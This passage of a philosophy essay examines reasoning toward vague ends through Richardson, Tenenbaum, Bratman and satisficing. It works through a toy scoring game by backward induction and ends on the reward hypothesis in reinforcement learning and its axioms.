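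Sometimes an encounter like this leads a person to replace an end instead of specifying it. Eugene Garver's review of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends* gives two examples of how ends change during deliberation. In one, someone begins by wanting national security, a result that may not depend on him, and comes to value courageous deeds for their own sake. In the other, someone who wants to be a doctor finds law school more appealing the more she sees of medicine. Garver describes the first as revising an end by specifying and limiting it. In the second, she has replaced her end, which clearly fails Richardson's second condition because becoming a lawyer is not a way of becoming a doctor.

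### The charge of arbitrariness

A Humean will object that specification only moves the arbitrary choice to another step. If "a good book about the village" permits both the oral history and the thriller, then something other than reason picks one. Richardson answers that the writer's other ends favour the oral history. But those ends are vague too. "Stay on good terms with the village" might mean sparing people's feelings, or it might mean treating them as adults who can cope with a novel. If she may specify all her ends together, she can make the thriller fit by choosing the second reading, so coherence would be very easy to achieve.

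Richardson has a reply, because he denies that a person's most general commitments are her firmest. Garver reports that Richardson criticises Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, for confusing how general a judgment is with how much authority it has. Some of people's firmest judgments are quite particular. The writer may be surer that she must not expose this old man's grief than of any theory of neighbourliness. If so, she can't simply reinterpret neighbourliness to suit the thriller, because any acceptable interpretation has to rule out exposing his grief.

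This rules out the claim that any specification is as good as any other, but it doesn't single out one as best. A memoir of her own childhood might also spare the old man and please her mother, and it might give her more scope as a stylist while recording fewer of the stories. To say which fits best, she would have to compare a gain in style with a loss of history. Richardson rejects Sidgwick's demand for a common measure of such gains. He says that the deliberator, as sovereign, rather than some ultimate principle, declares the argument closed. A sceptic could fairly take that as an admission that she just decides.

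The admission does limited damage to the view that specification makes action possible. She needs one acceptable book to work on, so it doesn't matter much if there were two, just as it doesn't matter much that the cook could have made a chocolate cake. The admission is more damaging if the aim was to show that people can work out what to live for by reasoning. Someone whose ends are all petty could specify each of them to fit the others perfectly. His life would be more coherent but just as petty, unless he also had a worthier commitment that conflicted with those ends.

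A related worry is that specification may never be finished. Timothy Furlan recounts that many bioethicists adopted Richardson's method because general principles are too indeterminate to apply directly, and because both deduction and simply balancing one principle against another have limitations. He also discusses a challenge to the idea of fully specified principles, which is that perhaps no code can capture what a good judge would see in every case. The visit to the old man suggests the same, since the writer found out what her end required by taking a step towards it. If that is typical, people alternate between specifying and acting, and the advice to specify first can only mean that they should specify enough for the next step.

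### Are constituents just another kind of means?

An instrumentalist could try to accommodate the whole proposal by treating reasoning from a whole to its parts as ordinary means-end reasoning. Eating the salad is a way of eating something vegetarian, and the interviews are part of the book. Candace Vogler takes roughly this view. On her broad conception, reasoning about means can concern how parts relate to wholes, as well as causes.

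Sylvan thinks this loses a real distinction. Instrumental reasoning, as he understands it, starts from an intention to bring about some state of affairs and a belief that an action would help, and ends with an intention to do that action in order to bring the state about. Someone who wants peace and thinks disarmament would promote it reasons this way when he decides to pursue disarmament. But suppose someone thinks he should respect a friend's privacy, asks himself what that involves, and decides to knock before entering her room and wait for an answer. Knocking and waiting is what respecting her privacy consists of on this occasion, not a means he uses to produce a quantity of respected privacy.

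Sylvan allows that an observer could model the knocking as a "constitutive means", though he, like Robert Audi, finds the phrase unhelpful. He also allows that the diner might have ordered the salad as a mere means, if she needed something vegetarian and found it just tolerable. The same choice can therefore come from either kind of reasoning, so it is hard for an observer to prove the instrumentalist description wrong.

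If "means" includes whatever an end consists in, then deliberating about means includes deliberating about what a good life or a good book would be. Instrumentalism was interesting because its defenders denied that people could reason about such things. If they use "means" this broadly, they no longer disagree with much that Richardson or Wiggins asserts.

It also matters whether someone has already settled what the whole is. A pianist learning a sonata can look up its movements in the score. The writer has nothing like a score for a good book, so when she decides that her book will consist of interviews, she is partly deciding what the whole will be. This seems different from finding the parts of something definite, even if both involve parts.

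O'Connell (2024), in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, goes further and argues that even ordinary means depend on how a person conceives of her end. He opposes what he calls the dominant view, on which whether one thing is a means to another is a fact about the world, independent of the agent's reasons. He argues instead that her conception of the end, including why she pursues it, directly determines what her instrumental thoughts are about. The village book shows why someone might find this attractive. Hiring a ghostwriter is an excellent means if the writer wants the stories in print, but not if she wants to have written something good herself, and "good book" could describe either end. A defender of the dominant view could say that these are two ends, each with its own causal facts. Either way, the writer has to know which end is hers before she can judge whether the ghostwriter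 would help.

### Finding out what one wanted all along

A different sceptic accepts that people make their ends more specific, but thinks they are learning what they already wanted rather than creating or choosing anything. Fehige's theory of desire makes this precise. Very roughly, a person desires something if she would be pleased to represent it to herself fully and vividly. When a child revels in picturing herself on a new bicycle, the revelling is her desire for it. The condition is hypothetical, so a father still cares about his children while he is thinking only about a dripping tap. Similarly, the writer could have wanted to write an oral history for years before the idea occurred to her, and she would learn of that desire from the pleasure she felt when it did.

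This account is plausible for some cases, since people do say "that's exactly what I want" about things they had never thought of. But Fehige's test applies only to something the person can grasp clearly, and "a good book" gives her very little to picture. When she tries, she probably pictures a particular book. So she has to think of the oral history, the memoir and the thriller before she can find out how each would make her feel, and thinking of them is a large part of specifying her end.

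All three books may please her. Fehige can rank them, because on his theory a stronger joy means a stronger desire. But if she pictures the thriller fully, she will also picture her neighbours reading it, and her pleasure will drop. Once her reactions reflect how each book would affect everything else she cares about, consulting them looks much like checking for fit. Wiggins's Aristotle would add that she may enjoy the thought of a book because she believes it would be a good thing to write, and that belief could be wrong. Millgram argues elsewhere that people learn from experience what matters. If he is right, her reactions today may be a poor guide to what she would value after a year of interviews.

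None of this completely refutes the sceptic, because it is hard to tell a desire that someone has just formed from one she has just noticed. But even if the sceptic is right that she discovers her specific end rather than forms it, she still has to discover it before choosing the means to it.

### Commissioning a design study

The objection most relevant to Aramis is that a vague end already anchors some steps. For anyone who wants a transit system like the one in the vision, the obvious next step is to pay engineers to study how it might work. That looks like an ordinary means, and the planners could identify it before they had specified anything. Kate takes a similar step when she talks to people about their jobs, as does the writer when she finds a desk.

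Sylvan distinguishes a necessary means, which is a step within the process of producing the result, from a precondition, which only puts a person in a position to start. Someone who goes to the park to fly a kite does not fly it by going to the park, and eating breakfast is not part of writing a paper in the afternoon. This distinction might help the specificationist. Perhaps a design study is likewise a precondition for building Aramis, and the planners would then have taken no means to Aramis until they knew what it was.

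This keeps the view technically intact but weakens it. The planners' thin description determined what the study should be about, so they did not commission a study of opera houses. It would also have given them grounds to complain if the engineers had come back with a better bus. Whatever we call the study, the planners undertook it for the sake of the end, and the end gave them some guidance on how to do it well.

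A more modest version of the view seems defensible. A vague end can anchor steps that help people work out what it should become, and steps that would help on nearly any way of specifying it, but not steps that help on one specification and are useless on another. For example, it makes sense to order cars for four passengers only after somebody has decided against cars for ten. On this view, people can start early if they put off such commitments until they have made the relevant part of the end specific. Michael Bratman's account of planning allows this, since he thinks that people normally adopt partial plans and fill them in as they go. Tenenbaum rejects even this modest requirement and holds that an end can guide action while it stays indeterminate.

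## Acting on an end without making it specific

Tenenbaum's account of instrumental reasoning begins with something the person is already doing, whereas most theories begin with a state of mind, such as a desire or a preference, and are about what a person in that state should choose. In his example, a person reasons from "I am making a cake" to "I am making the batter". Both actions take time, and neither requires a complete description of the cake.

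He calls this the extended theory of rationality. Brunero (2023), in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, sets out its core. The basic attitude is the intentional pursuit of an end, and the theory gives no grounds for criticising a single pursuit by itself. Someone pursuing an end must pursue some sufficient means to it, that is, a set of actions that together will achieve it. If she realises she cannot achieve all her ends together, she must give up at least one. Any other principle of instrumental rationality has to follow from these. They do not require her to find the best means, or to make the end definite before she starts.

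Tenenbaum contrasts this with decision theory, which he understands as requiring people to choose the option with the highest expected utility, the value of its possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood. In one of his examples, he daydreams through a subway ride to work. He could have graded a paper, read a book or moved to a slightly better seat, and if any of these had greater utility, he fell short of the decision theorist's ideal. A decision theorist will excuse this because people have limited minds and should not try to optimise every minute. Tenenbaum thinks he needs no excuse, because he was riding the subway to get to work and he got there.

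Tenenbaum traces the problem to what decision theorists assume about people's ends. His own ends include doing his job and reading novels, but they do not determine whether a life with 3,182 novels and barely adequate work is better than one with 3,181 novels and slightly more work. He argues that a theory of instrumental rationality should not forbid such ends. Anyone who tolerates Hume's man, who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger, should also tolerate a man whose ends leave some comparisons open. Some versions of decision theory allow gaps in a person's preferences, so his argument does not refute the whole approach, though he thinks even those versions start from the wrong attitude.

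### The cake and the radio

Making a cake is what Tenenbaum calls a "gappy action". Between whipping the eggs and measuring the flour, a cook might check on the cat or listen to the radio. She does neither for the sake of the cake, but baking it still limits what she may do in the gaps. If a friend rings to ask for help moving house, she has to refuse because she is baking.

Suppose the cook has no six o'clock deadline and just wants to bake a cake today. She has whipped the eggs and sits down to listen to the radio. In the version of the case in Brains Blog's *Rational Powers in Action III*, her mixer drowns out the radio, so she can't listen while she bakes. If she listens for hours, the eggs will turn to mush. But her end leaves open how tasty the cake has to be and how late it can be ready. So there seems to be no exact moment when one more millisecond of radio would make it too late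 to bake an acceptable cake.

This causes trouble because she is enjoying the programme. At any moment she would prefer to listen for one more millisecond, since a millisecond makes no difference to the cake. If she always acts on that preference, she will never bake it. So rationality cannot require her always to do what she most prefers, or she could not pursue the end. It also cannot require her to get up at one exact moment, because she could have got up slightly later and still taken sufficient means to an acceptable cake.

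Tenenbaum concludes that, for the sake of the cake, she has permission to pass over the option she most prefers, and that she must use this permission at some point. Any point will do if it clearly leaves her enough time to bake and clearly lets her listen to the radio for a reasonable time.

It follows that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A cook who kept listening until it was clearly too late to make her cake did nothing wrong at 2:15, or a millisecond later, because she did not have to get up just then. But over the whole afternoon, she failed to take the means to her end of making the cake. Tenenbaum's nonsupervenience thesis is that a person's rationality over an interval does not depend solely on her rationality at each moment in it.

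In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman describe someone who wants to buy milk on the way home and will pass seven shops. He can skip the first six, but then he has to stop at the seventh. Writing a book takes many sessions, but the writer never reaches one she has to use, because she could miss any particular session and still finish. On many afternoons she would prefer to do something else. If she always did, she would never write the book, even though she would rather work at every opportunity than not write it.

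An hour of typing on a particular Sunday is neither necessary nor sufficient for writing the book. Tenenbaum and Raffman call it a general means because the writer has to perform enough actions of that type but needn't perform any particular one.

### Good enough as an ideal

Satisficing means settling for an option that is good enough. One defence of it is that looking for the best option isn't worth the effort, but Schmidtz points out in *Rationality Within Reason* (1992) that this is an optimiser's reason. An optimiser stops searching when she expects to lose more than she would gain by continuing. A satisficer stops because she thinks she has found something good enough. They might stop at the same option, but they rely on different information.

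In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum describes buying a pair of shoes at the second shop he visits. A friend points out that Toronto has dozens more shoe shops, that one of them very probably sells a nicer pair for less, and that he still has time to return these. To defend the purchase, an optimiser would have to show that more shopping was not worth the effort. Tenenbaum instead defends satisficing on the grounds that when someone pursues several indeterminate ends at once, there is often no best combination of them. The cook, for example, could always add another millisecond of radio.

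Most ends rank the ways of realising them, so not every acceptable option will do. Someone who can build a house from sticks, straw or bricks, with no other end at stake, has to choose bricks, even if a straw house would be acceptable. If one of two hikes is better for every end the walker has in going, she has to take that one. So "good enough" mainly matters where ends compete, as the cake competes with the radio. Although the writer must not make a chapter worse for no reason, she may stop revising it in order to see her friends.

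### The self-torturer

A decision theorist can reply that there must be a best moment to turn off the radio, even if nobody knows when it is. Tenenbaum's main argument against this uses a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A woman agrees to wear a device that gives her a constant electric shock. It starts at setting 0, where she feels nothing. She receives $100,000 each time she turns it up by one setting, but she can never turn it down. She cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, although the highest settings are agony. With a thousand settings, she can earn $100 million. Taking the money seems sensible at each step, but if she always takes it, she will end up in so much pain that she would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

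The woman wants money and dislikes pain, as most people do, but her preferences run in a circle. She prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on, yet she prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. Standard decision theorists count such preferences as irrational because no assignment of utilities can represent them. Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, agrees with Quinn that simply dismissing her preferences is too easy.

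On Tenenbaum's theory, the self-torturer, like the cook, is pursuing indeterminate ends: making money and living a relatively painless life. She must stop at a setting that is acceptable for both ends, but she may choose any such setting, even though she would prefer the next one. A decision theorist is committed to there being a last setting at which she may stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that this violates a condition they call nonsegmentation, on which she must stop before the end of the series but could take the money if offered any single step by itself.

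Their example is Barry, whose chronic back pain is exactly as bad as the shock at the last setting the decision theorist permits. Researchers make him a one-time offer of $100,000 for an injection that will worsen his pain by an amount he cannot feel. Calling him irrational for accepting would be strange. But he faces the same two levels of pain, for the same money, as a self-torturer at that setting, so a decision theorist who tells her to stop has to tell Barry to refuse. Tenenbaum can treat them differently, because only her choice belongs to a series that threatens her end of a relatively painless life.

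One reply is that the self-torturer already has $20 million at setting 200, so another $100,000 means less to her than to most people. In a note to his Brains Blog post, Tenenbaum therefore assumes that Barry, the person in the one-off case, is equally wealthy. This makes it a little less obvious that Barry should accept, though he still cannot feel the harm the injection does him.

The decision theorist's best reply comes from Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, whom Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss. Suppose the self-torturer first tries the settings in different orders and describes how each one feels. She calls one setting slightly painful 96.3 per cent of the time and moderately painful 3.7 per cent, and for the next setting she does so 96 and 4 per cent of the time. Some neighbouring settings must differ like this, because she can easily tell the first setting from the last. So she has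 evidence that the higher setting hurts more, even if she can't feel the difference on any one occasion. She should weigh this small expected increase in pain against the money, and eventually the money won't be worth it. The same reasoning would apply to Barry, whose case may seem clear only because people treat a difference they can't feel as no difference.

Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that she may care only about how she feels now, not about how she would describe it on other occasions. They also offer a case that the reply does not fit. Suppose each cigarette gives a smoker the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. The balance of pleasure and risk is then the same for every cigarette. If her preferences stay the same, orthodox decision theory counts only never smoking and always smoking as rational. But someone who smokes a few cigarettes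 and then quits, to avoid endangering her life too much, seems perfectly rational.

A decision theorist could accept this result and say that the smoker misjudged the risk either when she smoked or when she quit. This is consistent, so the argument does not refute decision theory outright. But the position also implies that anyone who sometimes speeds slightly to get to a meeting, and would never make a habit of it, has made a similar mistake. Tenenbaum avoids this implication, but he has to treat two choices between the same outcomes differently because one of them belongs to a series.

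### Bratman's partial plans

Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) uses partial plans to explain how people act before they have settled the details. A writer who plans to spend this year on a book about her village may not have decided whether to do interviews. But her plan already gives her the problem of how to go about it, and it screens out incompatible options, such as a year's job abroad, so she doesn't have to reconsider everything whenever one comes up. For this to work, her plans have to be consistent with each other and with her beliefs, she has to fill in the means in time, and she can't drop a plan too easily.

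A cook who followed Bratman would decide before sitting down to return to the kitchen at half past two. A self-torturer would decide in advance to stop at, say, setting 25. Mayr (2023), in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, quotes Bratman's argument that the self-torturer should then keep to her decision. If she asks what would happen if she abandoned it, she may reasonably answer that she would slide all the way to setting 1,000. Tenenbaum replies that she needs a reason to believe she will go to the end if she doesn't stick to the plan, since she might stop at 26. Mayr partly defends Bratman, arguing that a serious risk of not stopping later is enough to make stopping at 25 sensible, and that if she was always sure to stop in time, she never needed the plan.

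Tenenbaum agrees with Bratman that desires and preferences alone cannot explain how people act over time, but he denies that intentions about the future are a special state of mind that needs its own rules. In *The Vice of Procrastination*, he treats plans, policies and long-term projects as ordinary actions when judging whether someone is rational. For example, a cook turns down a friend because she is baking and cannot also do what her friend suggests. This explanation needs no separate rule about intentions.

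A novelist likewise follows a policy of writing 2,000 words a week for the sake of the novel. An ideally rational novelist would not need such a policy, but most people find it hard to spread enough work over enough days. A strict policy helps but makes them less flexible. For example, someone who never leaves home between nine and seven on Wednesdays cannot pursue anything that requires going out then.

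Bratman's theory seems to do better with Larry, who is choosing between becoming a professional footballer and being a stay-at-home dad and cannot rank either above the other. He decides on football and spends $200 on a ball and net. Ten minutes later he changes his mind and now needs a $200 DVD on how to be a stay-at-home dad. Bratman calls this wavering "brute shuffling". Tenenbaum grants that it looks foolish, but he doesn't count it as irrational unless Larry does it so often that he no longer has enough money. Andreou thinks something has gone wrong even when the waste is small, because Larry could have had the same life for $200 less. In *Rational Powers in Interaction*, Tenenbaum (2023) replies to her on other points but not on this one.

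### Ends not yet pursued and means that may not work

Brunero argues that a theory that begins with action misses irrationality that can occur before a person acts. Suppose a man decides to swim in tomorrow's race and knows he has to register online within the next few minutes, but does not intend to register. He already seems irrational, although he has done nothing towards swimming in the race. In his book, Tenenbaum suggests that forming an intention can be the opening gap in a gappy action. Brunero answers that if the man never does anything further, there are no other parts of the action for the gap to come before. He suggests counting intentions about the future as basic attitudes too.

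Tenenbaum replies that the man has already started pursuing the race if he has turned down a party because of it. If he has done nothing in light of his decision, the conflict may be between his beliefs, since he seems to believe both that he will swim and that he will not do what swimming requires. This dispute matters less for someone already working on her book than for someone who has only resolved to write one.

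Brunero's other objection bears more directly on open-ended goals. Patty, who chairs a philosophy department, is trying to get permission to hire a logician. She knows blackmailing the dean would work but refuses on principle, so she lobbies the hiring committee and writes a detailed proposal instead. She does not know whether these will be enough. She is therefore knowingly failing to take sufficient means to her end, but she does not seem irrational.

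Tenenbaum answers that Patty is trying to get a hire, which is a different action from getting one, and that lobbying is sufficient for trying. Brunero thinks this counts too many people as rational. He imagines another Patty, who could secure the post by collecting some paperwork from Mathematics Hall but has an intense phobia of the building. She also lobbies the committee, so by the same reasoning she is merely trying and is just as rational. Tenenbaum replies that if the phobia makes the visit so unpleasant that she has adopted the end of avoiding the building, no theory of rationality should count her as irrational. He admits to misgivings about whether his theory can explain what is wrong if she is acting against her better judgment.

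Hardly anyone who starts a book knows of means sufficient to make it good. On Tenenbaum's view, the writer is therefore trying to write a good book. He holds that trying has its own standards: other things being equal, she should choose the way of trying that is more likely to succeed. But Paul's *Rational powers and inaction* questions his decision to give priority to cases in which people know what will work, and Tenenbaum concedes in reply that he has not fully developed his treatment of risk and uncertainty. The theory would have to rely mainly on that treatment to account for many open-ended goals.

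### How much guidance "enough" gives

Mayr goes to the beach meaning to read *War and Peace* during his holiday. Whenever he wonders whether to read another chapter or go for a swim, he would rather swim, and Tenenbaum's theory permits him to. Mayr doesn't object to having several permissible options, since someone who wants a coffee may choose a cappuccino or a latte. But wanting a coffee rules some things out, whereas his wish to read the novel seems to rule out nothing he would like to do at any particular moment, so he asks how that wish can be guiding him.

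Tenenbaum answers that "Do it enough times" is all the guidance his principle can give in such a case, and that anything more specific would be arbitrary. He compares the case to that of a skydiver waiting at the open door of a plane. She needs a little time to collect herself, but if she waits too long, the crew will close the door. She has to jump soon enough, and no theory could specify the precise moment.

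The comparison is helpful, but the skydiver can see the guide waiting and knows that the door will soon close, while the reader may not notice that he is running out of time until the last days of his holiday. Tenenbaum accepts that people often need an intermediate policy, such as reading ten pages before breakfast. If someone expects to keep putting the book off, sufficient means will include adopting such a policy. The policy makes his means specific without changing his end.

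Mayr also asks about a writer who wastes his first weeks watching football, then adopts a stricter routine and finishes a decent book. Tenenbaum holds that the writer was rational throughout relative to the end of writing the book, because he achieved it by pursuing it competently. Mayr finds it more natural to say that he was irrational at first and later corrected himself. During those first weeks, the writer could not have known that he would find a better routine, so he could not tell whether he was complying with the principle that was supposed to guide him. In his reply, Tenenbaum explains why he need not count the finished project as a failure, but not how the writer could have told at the time whether he was doing enough.

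Andreou suggests that a person may be irrational at a particular moment because of a larger action in progress. Someone can be crossing a street even if she never reaches the other side, so perhaps someone who watches television instead of writing can already be frittering away her life. Tenenbaum thinks that frittering away one's life is more like killing someone, which nobody has been doing unless the victim eventually dies, so if the television watcher reforms in time, she was never frittering away her life. He adds that giving up the stronger version of his claim would not seriously damage the theory.

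### What counts as acceptable

Much of the theory depends on what counts as "acceptable". Suppose the self-torturer finds setting 0 satisfactory but would find things great at setting 20. Andreou thinks staying at 0 would be irrational. She proposes that where every option has some other option ranked above it, an acceptable one must fall squarely within the highest category available. If every option is either bad or terrible, a bad one is acceptable.

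Tenenbaum agrees that such categories make sense within a single end. For example, a meal at a famous restaurant in Copenhagen is superb, and one at his local taqueria is pretty good. He doubts that they apply directly to a combination of money and pain, because he doesn't see what would determine the category. On his account, the self-torturer might begin by wanting as much money as possible and no pain at all. When she sees that these are incompatible, she might replace them with a significant amount of money and no more than a little pain, and stop at a setting that satisfies both. She would not be specifying her ends in Richardson's sense, because she could achieve the new ends without achieving the old ones, and because "no pain at all" is more definite than "no more than a little pain."

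The agent still has to recognise an acceptable result. Tenenbaum treats actions in progress as the conclusions of reasoning. Haase objects, in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, that reasoning about how to build a house concludes only when the house is complete. Tenenbaum tentatively replies that completing an action includes being aware that it is complete. If he distractedly keeps pouring soup into a guest's bowl until it runs onto the table, he has not completed the action of filling the bowl. He can leave open exactly how full the bowl should be, but he has to notice when it is full enough.

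This end anchors the cook's reasoning more loosely than wanting a frosted cake by six did. It still determines which types of action are means, rules out anything that would prevent an acceptable cake, and gives her clear cases of doing enough and of doing too little. It does not settle what she should do at a particular moment or exactly where enough begins. It also does not help someone who cannot recognise even the clear cases.

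A writer can start on "a good book about the village" under these conditions, because an interview with an old fisherman could be part of such a book. She does not have to decide first that it will be an oral history, though a defender of specification would want her to. But suppose she spends one week on interviews, the next on the plot of a thriller, and then returns to the interviews. Each week's work is a means to some good book about the village, and on Tenenbaum's theory she need not choose between the oral history and the thriller until a lack of progress threatens both. She could lose several years this way and still finish in time. Bratman would have her settle on one book and keep to it unless something changed. Tenenbaum could recommend the same decision only as a policy for someone who might otherwise never finish.

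## Planning for the highest score

A writer has to judge for herself whether her book is good enough, whereas a player can read her score off the board. Even so, "get a high score" can mean at least three things: reaching a threshold, such as 5 points; beating a previous best; or scoring as much as possible.

Someone who wants at least 5 points can use regression, because every final score either reaches 5 or falls short of it. Someone who wants to beat a previous best of 4 has the same target if the game awards only whole points. If she always wants to beat her own best, each success raises the target and she never finishes, but like the robot that keeps refilling its tank, she always has a definite state to aim for.

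"Score as much as possible" does not describe a final state in this way. A score of 5 does not show whether she could have scored more, because that depends on what she would have scored with other plans. She therefore needs a method for comparing plans.

### The banking game

Suppose a game lasts three turns and has a value that starts at 1. On each turn the player either banks or builds. Banking adds the current value to her score and leaves the value unchanged. Building scores nothing but raises the value by 2. A player who banks every time gets 3 points.

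Backward induction finds the best plan by solving the last turn first. On turn 3 the player should bank, whatever the value is, because building helps only on later turns and there are none. Once she knows what she will do on turn 3, she can solve turn 2, and then turn 1.

| Turn | Value | Total from here if she banks | Total from here if she builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 3 or 5 | The value | 0 | Bank |
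| 2 | 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 | Bank |
| 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 | Build |
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 6 = 6 | Build |

The best plan is to build, bank and bank again, for 6 points. For each situation, the player carries back the most points she can still score from there, instead of the list of required facts used in regression. Once she has finished, she can restate her goal as "score 6", and regression would work on that. So her goal was definite all along, although she had to solve the game to find out what it was.

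With only three turns, she could have listed all eight plans. A game of a hundred turns has more than 10³⁰ plans but only about five thousand combinations of turn and value, so backward induction is still easy. She should build for the first fifty turns and bank for the last fifty, which scores 5,050 points. Her first move depends on how many turns there are, since in a game of one turn she should bank immediately.

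### Removing the last turn

Now suppose that banking ends the game. With three turns, the best plan is to build twice and then bank, for 5 points. If there is no last turn, the player can build for as long as she likes. Banking after n builds scores 2n + 1, so every stopping point is worse than the next one, but never banking scores 0. She can't use backward induction because she has no last turn to start from.

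John Pollock described a choice like this in 1983, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever, so when should its owner drink it? Landesman (1995), *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, describes the same problem for altruists. Someone sets up a trust that will one day pay for famine relief, and the money grows somewhat faster than famine and poverty do. Waiting another year always seems to do more good, but if the trust always waits, it never feeds anyone.

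Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can choose rationally in such a case. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, imagines a genie who will grant any degree of well-being a person names. Roy Sorensen holds that any choice is irrational, because the person could have named something better. Pollock, Schmidtz and others think she may rationally pick some arbitrarily high degree. Sorensen's argument is simple, but it implies that asking for an enormously good life is irrational, just as asking for a barely tolerable one is.

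Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, consider someone to whom God offers any finite lifespan she asks for. They rank her choices, with two years better than one and three better still, but they think no single choice is the rational one. If extra years matter less and less to her, so that the value of her life approaches a ceiling, they can at least advise her to name a very large number, which will get her close to it. If every year counts equally, there is no ceiling, and a number is large only relative to a stipulated threshold.

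In the cases so far, the person chooses once, but a player in the endless game chooses on every turn. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss a man in Purgatory who can earn two days in Heaven by spending a day in Hell. At the end of each day in Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell. He always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues think his mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

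The player can make the same mistake. Building is better than banking only if she will bank on some later turn. If she expects to build forever, she should bank now, since even 1 point is better than none. If she is sure she will bank next turn, she should build now. But if she is just as sure of this every turn, she will never bank, even though each choice was right given what she expected.

She could solve this by binding herself at the start, for example by setting a machine to build a hundred times and then bank, for 201 points. Resolving to do this might not be enough, because when the time comes to bank, one more build will again look better. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that some people who come to ruin in this way are perfectly rational and only lack the power to bind themselves. They reject any norm that applies to a whole series of choices but not to the individual ones, arguing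 that people face decisions one at a time.

This contradicts Tenenbaum's claim that someone can be irrational over an afternoon without being irrational at any moment in it. The endless game doesn't settle the dispute, because a critic can often find fault with a particular choice. For example, a player who has wrongly predicted a thousand times that she will bank next turn has strong evidence that the same prediction would be wrong again.

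### Simon and good enough

Herbert Simon proposed satisficing in the 1950s for people who cannot carry out the calculations that maximising requires. The player in the banking game knows every option and what it leads to, but someone selling a house does not know which buyers will turn up or what they will offer. On Simon's account, she sets an aspiration level, such as $150,000, considers offers as they arrive, and accepts the first that reaches it. She lowers the level if acceptable offers are hard to find and raises it if they are easy.

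An aspiration level turns a house seller's goal of getting as much as possible into a threshold, such as $150,000, so she can plan backward from it. To sell at that price, she needs a buyer willing to pay it, so she has to advertise the house. She does not need to know the highest price anyone would pay.

However, an offer's being good enough does not by itself explain why she may accept it. Tenenbaum points out that she may reasonably accept $150,000 when holding out would probably bring in more, but if a buyer writes down two offers, $150,000 and $160,000, and all else is equal, taking the lower one would be obviously irrational. A maximiser can explain the difference, since only holding out would take up her time and disturb her peace of mind. Tenenbaum notes that Simon was not defending "proper" satisficing, Tenenbaum's term for a rule whose validity does not depend on its maximising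 anything. *We Are Optimizers*, a critique of satisficing, traces many later arguments for proper satisficing back to Simon's points about options that resist comparison and about how much optimising demands.

The endless game does not support the stronger view either. Tucker distinguishes someone who wants only a good-enough amount from someone who wants as much as she can get but has a special reason to take less. A player who banks at 201 may well be the second kind, because she may want the highest score possible and stop only because there isn't one. A satisficer in Tucker's sense would be a player of the three-turn game who knows how to score 6 but settles for 5, with nothing else to gain, because she wants only a good-enough score.

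Many philosophers object that a person always has some reason to choose a better option, and that she may turn it down only if she also has a reason to turn it down. Tucker thinks this objection and two others fail, but also that nobody has yet given a good argument for such satisficing. Simon's practical advice does not depend on the outcome of this debate, since the house seller has other things to do with her time.

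### What a score needs

A player can use a score to rank results, but to work backward from it to an action, she also needs a model of what her actions do. She could fill in the table for the banking game only because she knew that building raises the value by 2. If the buttons had no labels, she could still have told which of two final scores was higher, but not which button to press.

If she wants the best score, it also helps to have a horizon, as in the three-turn game, or a discount, which makes later points count for less. Suppose the endless game runs on an unreliable machine, and after every build there is a one-in-ten chance of a power cut that wipes out the game. If she plans to build n times and then bank, her expected score is

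0.9ⁿ × (2n + 1)

Her expected score peaks at about 7.36 points with nine builds, so she should build nine times and bank 19 points if the power holds. The same considerations may give Landesman's altruist a reason to stop delaying payment, since a real trust can collapse, and people who starve this year will not benefit from a larger payment later.

A discount creates a best time to stop only if it shrinks the score faster than waiting increases it. If each build doubled the value, it would multiply her expected score by 1.8 despite the power cuts, and there would again be no best time to stop. There also has to be a maximum that she can reach. If a wine's quality gets ever closer to 10 without reaching it, its owner has no best day to drink it, though on any sufficiently late day the quality will be very close to 10.

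A player with a threshold needs none of this except the model. Suppose she wants at least 101 points in the endless game, on a machine that works. She needs a value of at least 101 before she banks, at least 99 before the last build, at least 97 before the one before that, and so on down to her starting value of 1. So she builds fifty times and banks. This chain is as definite as the cook's, but the goal "score as much as possible" gave her no reason to choose 101 over 103 as her threshold.

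### The reward hypothesis

Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, often assume that scores can express any goal. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, having any goal or purpose can be understood as trying to maximise the expected total of a single number received over time. If he is right, writing a good book is also a matter of getting a high score, and the only difficulty is finding the scoring rule.

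In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are finite sequences of what the agent observes and does. Since results can be uncertain, the preferences also cover gambles between histories. An agent prefers one way of behaving to another if, from some point on, it always prefers the history or gamble that the first produces. The preferences must satisfy five axioms.

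- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and C is at least as good as one between B and C with the same odds.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
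- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor for that step, from 0 to 1.

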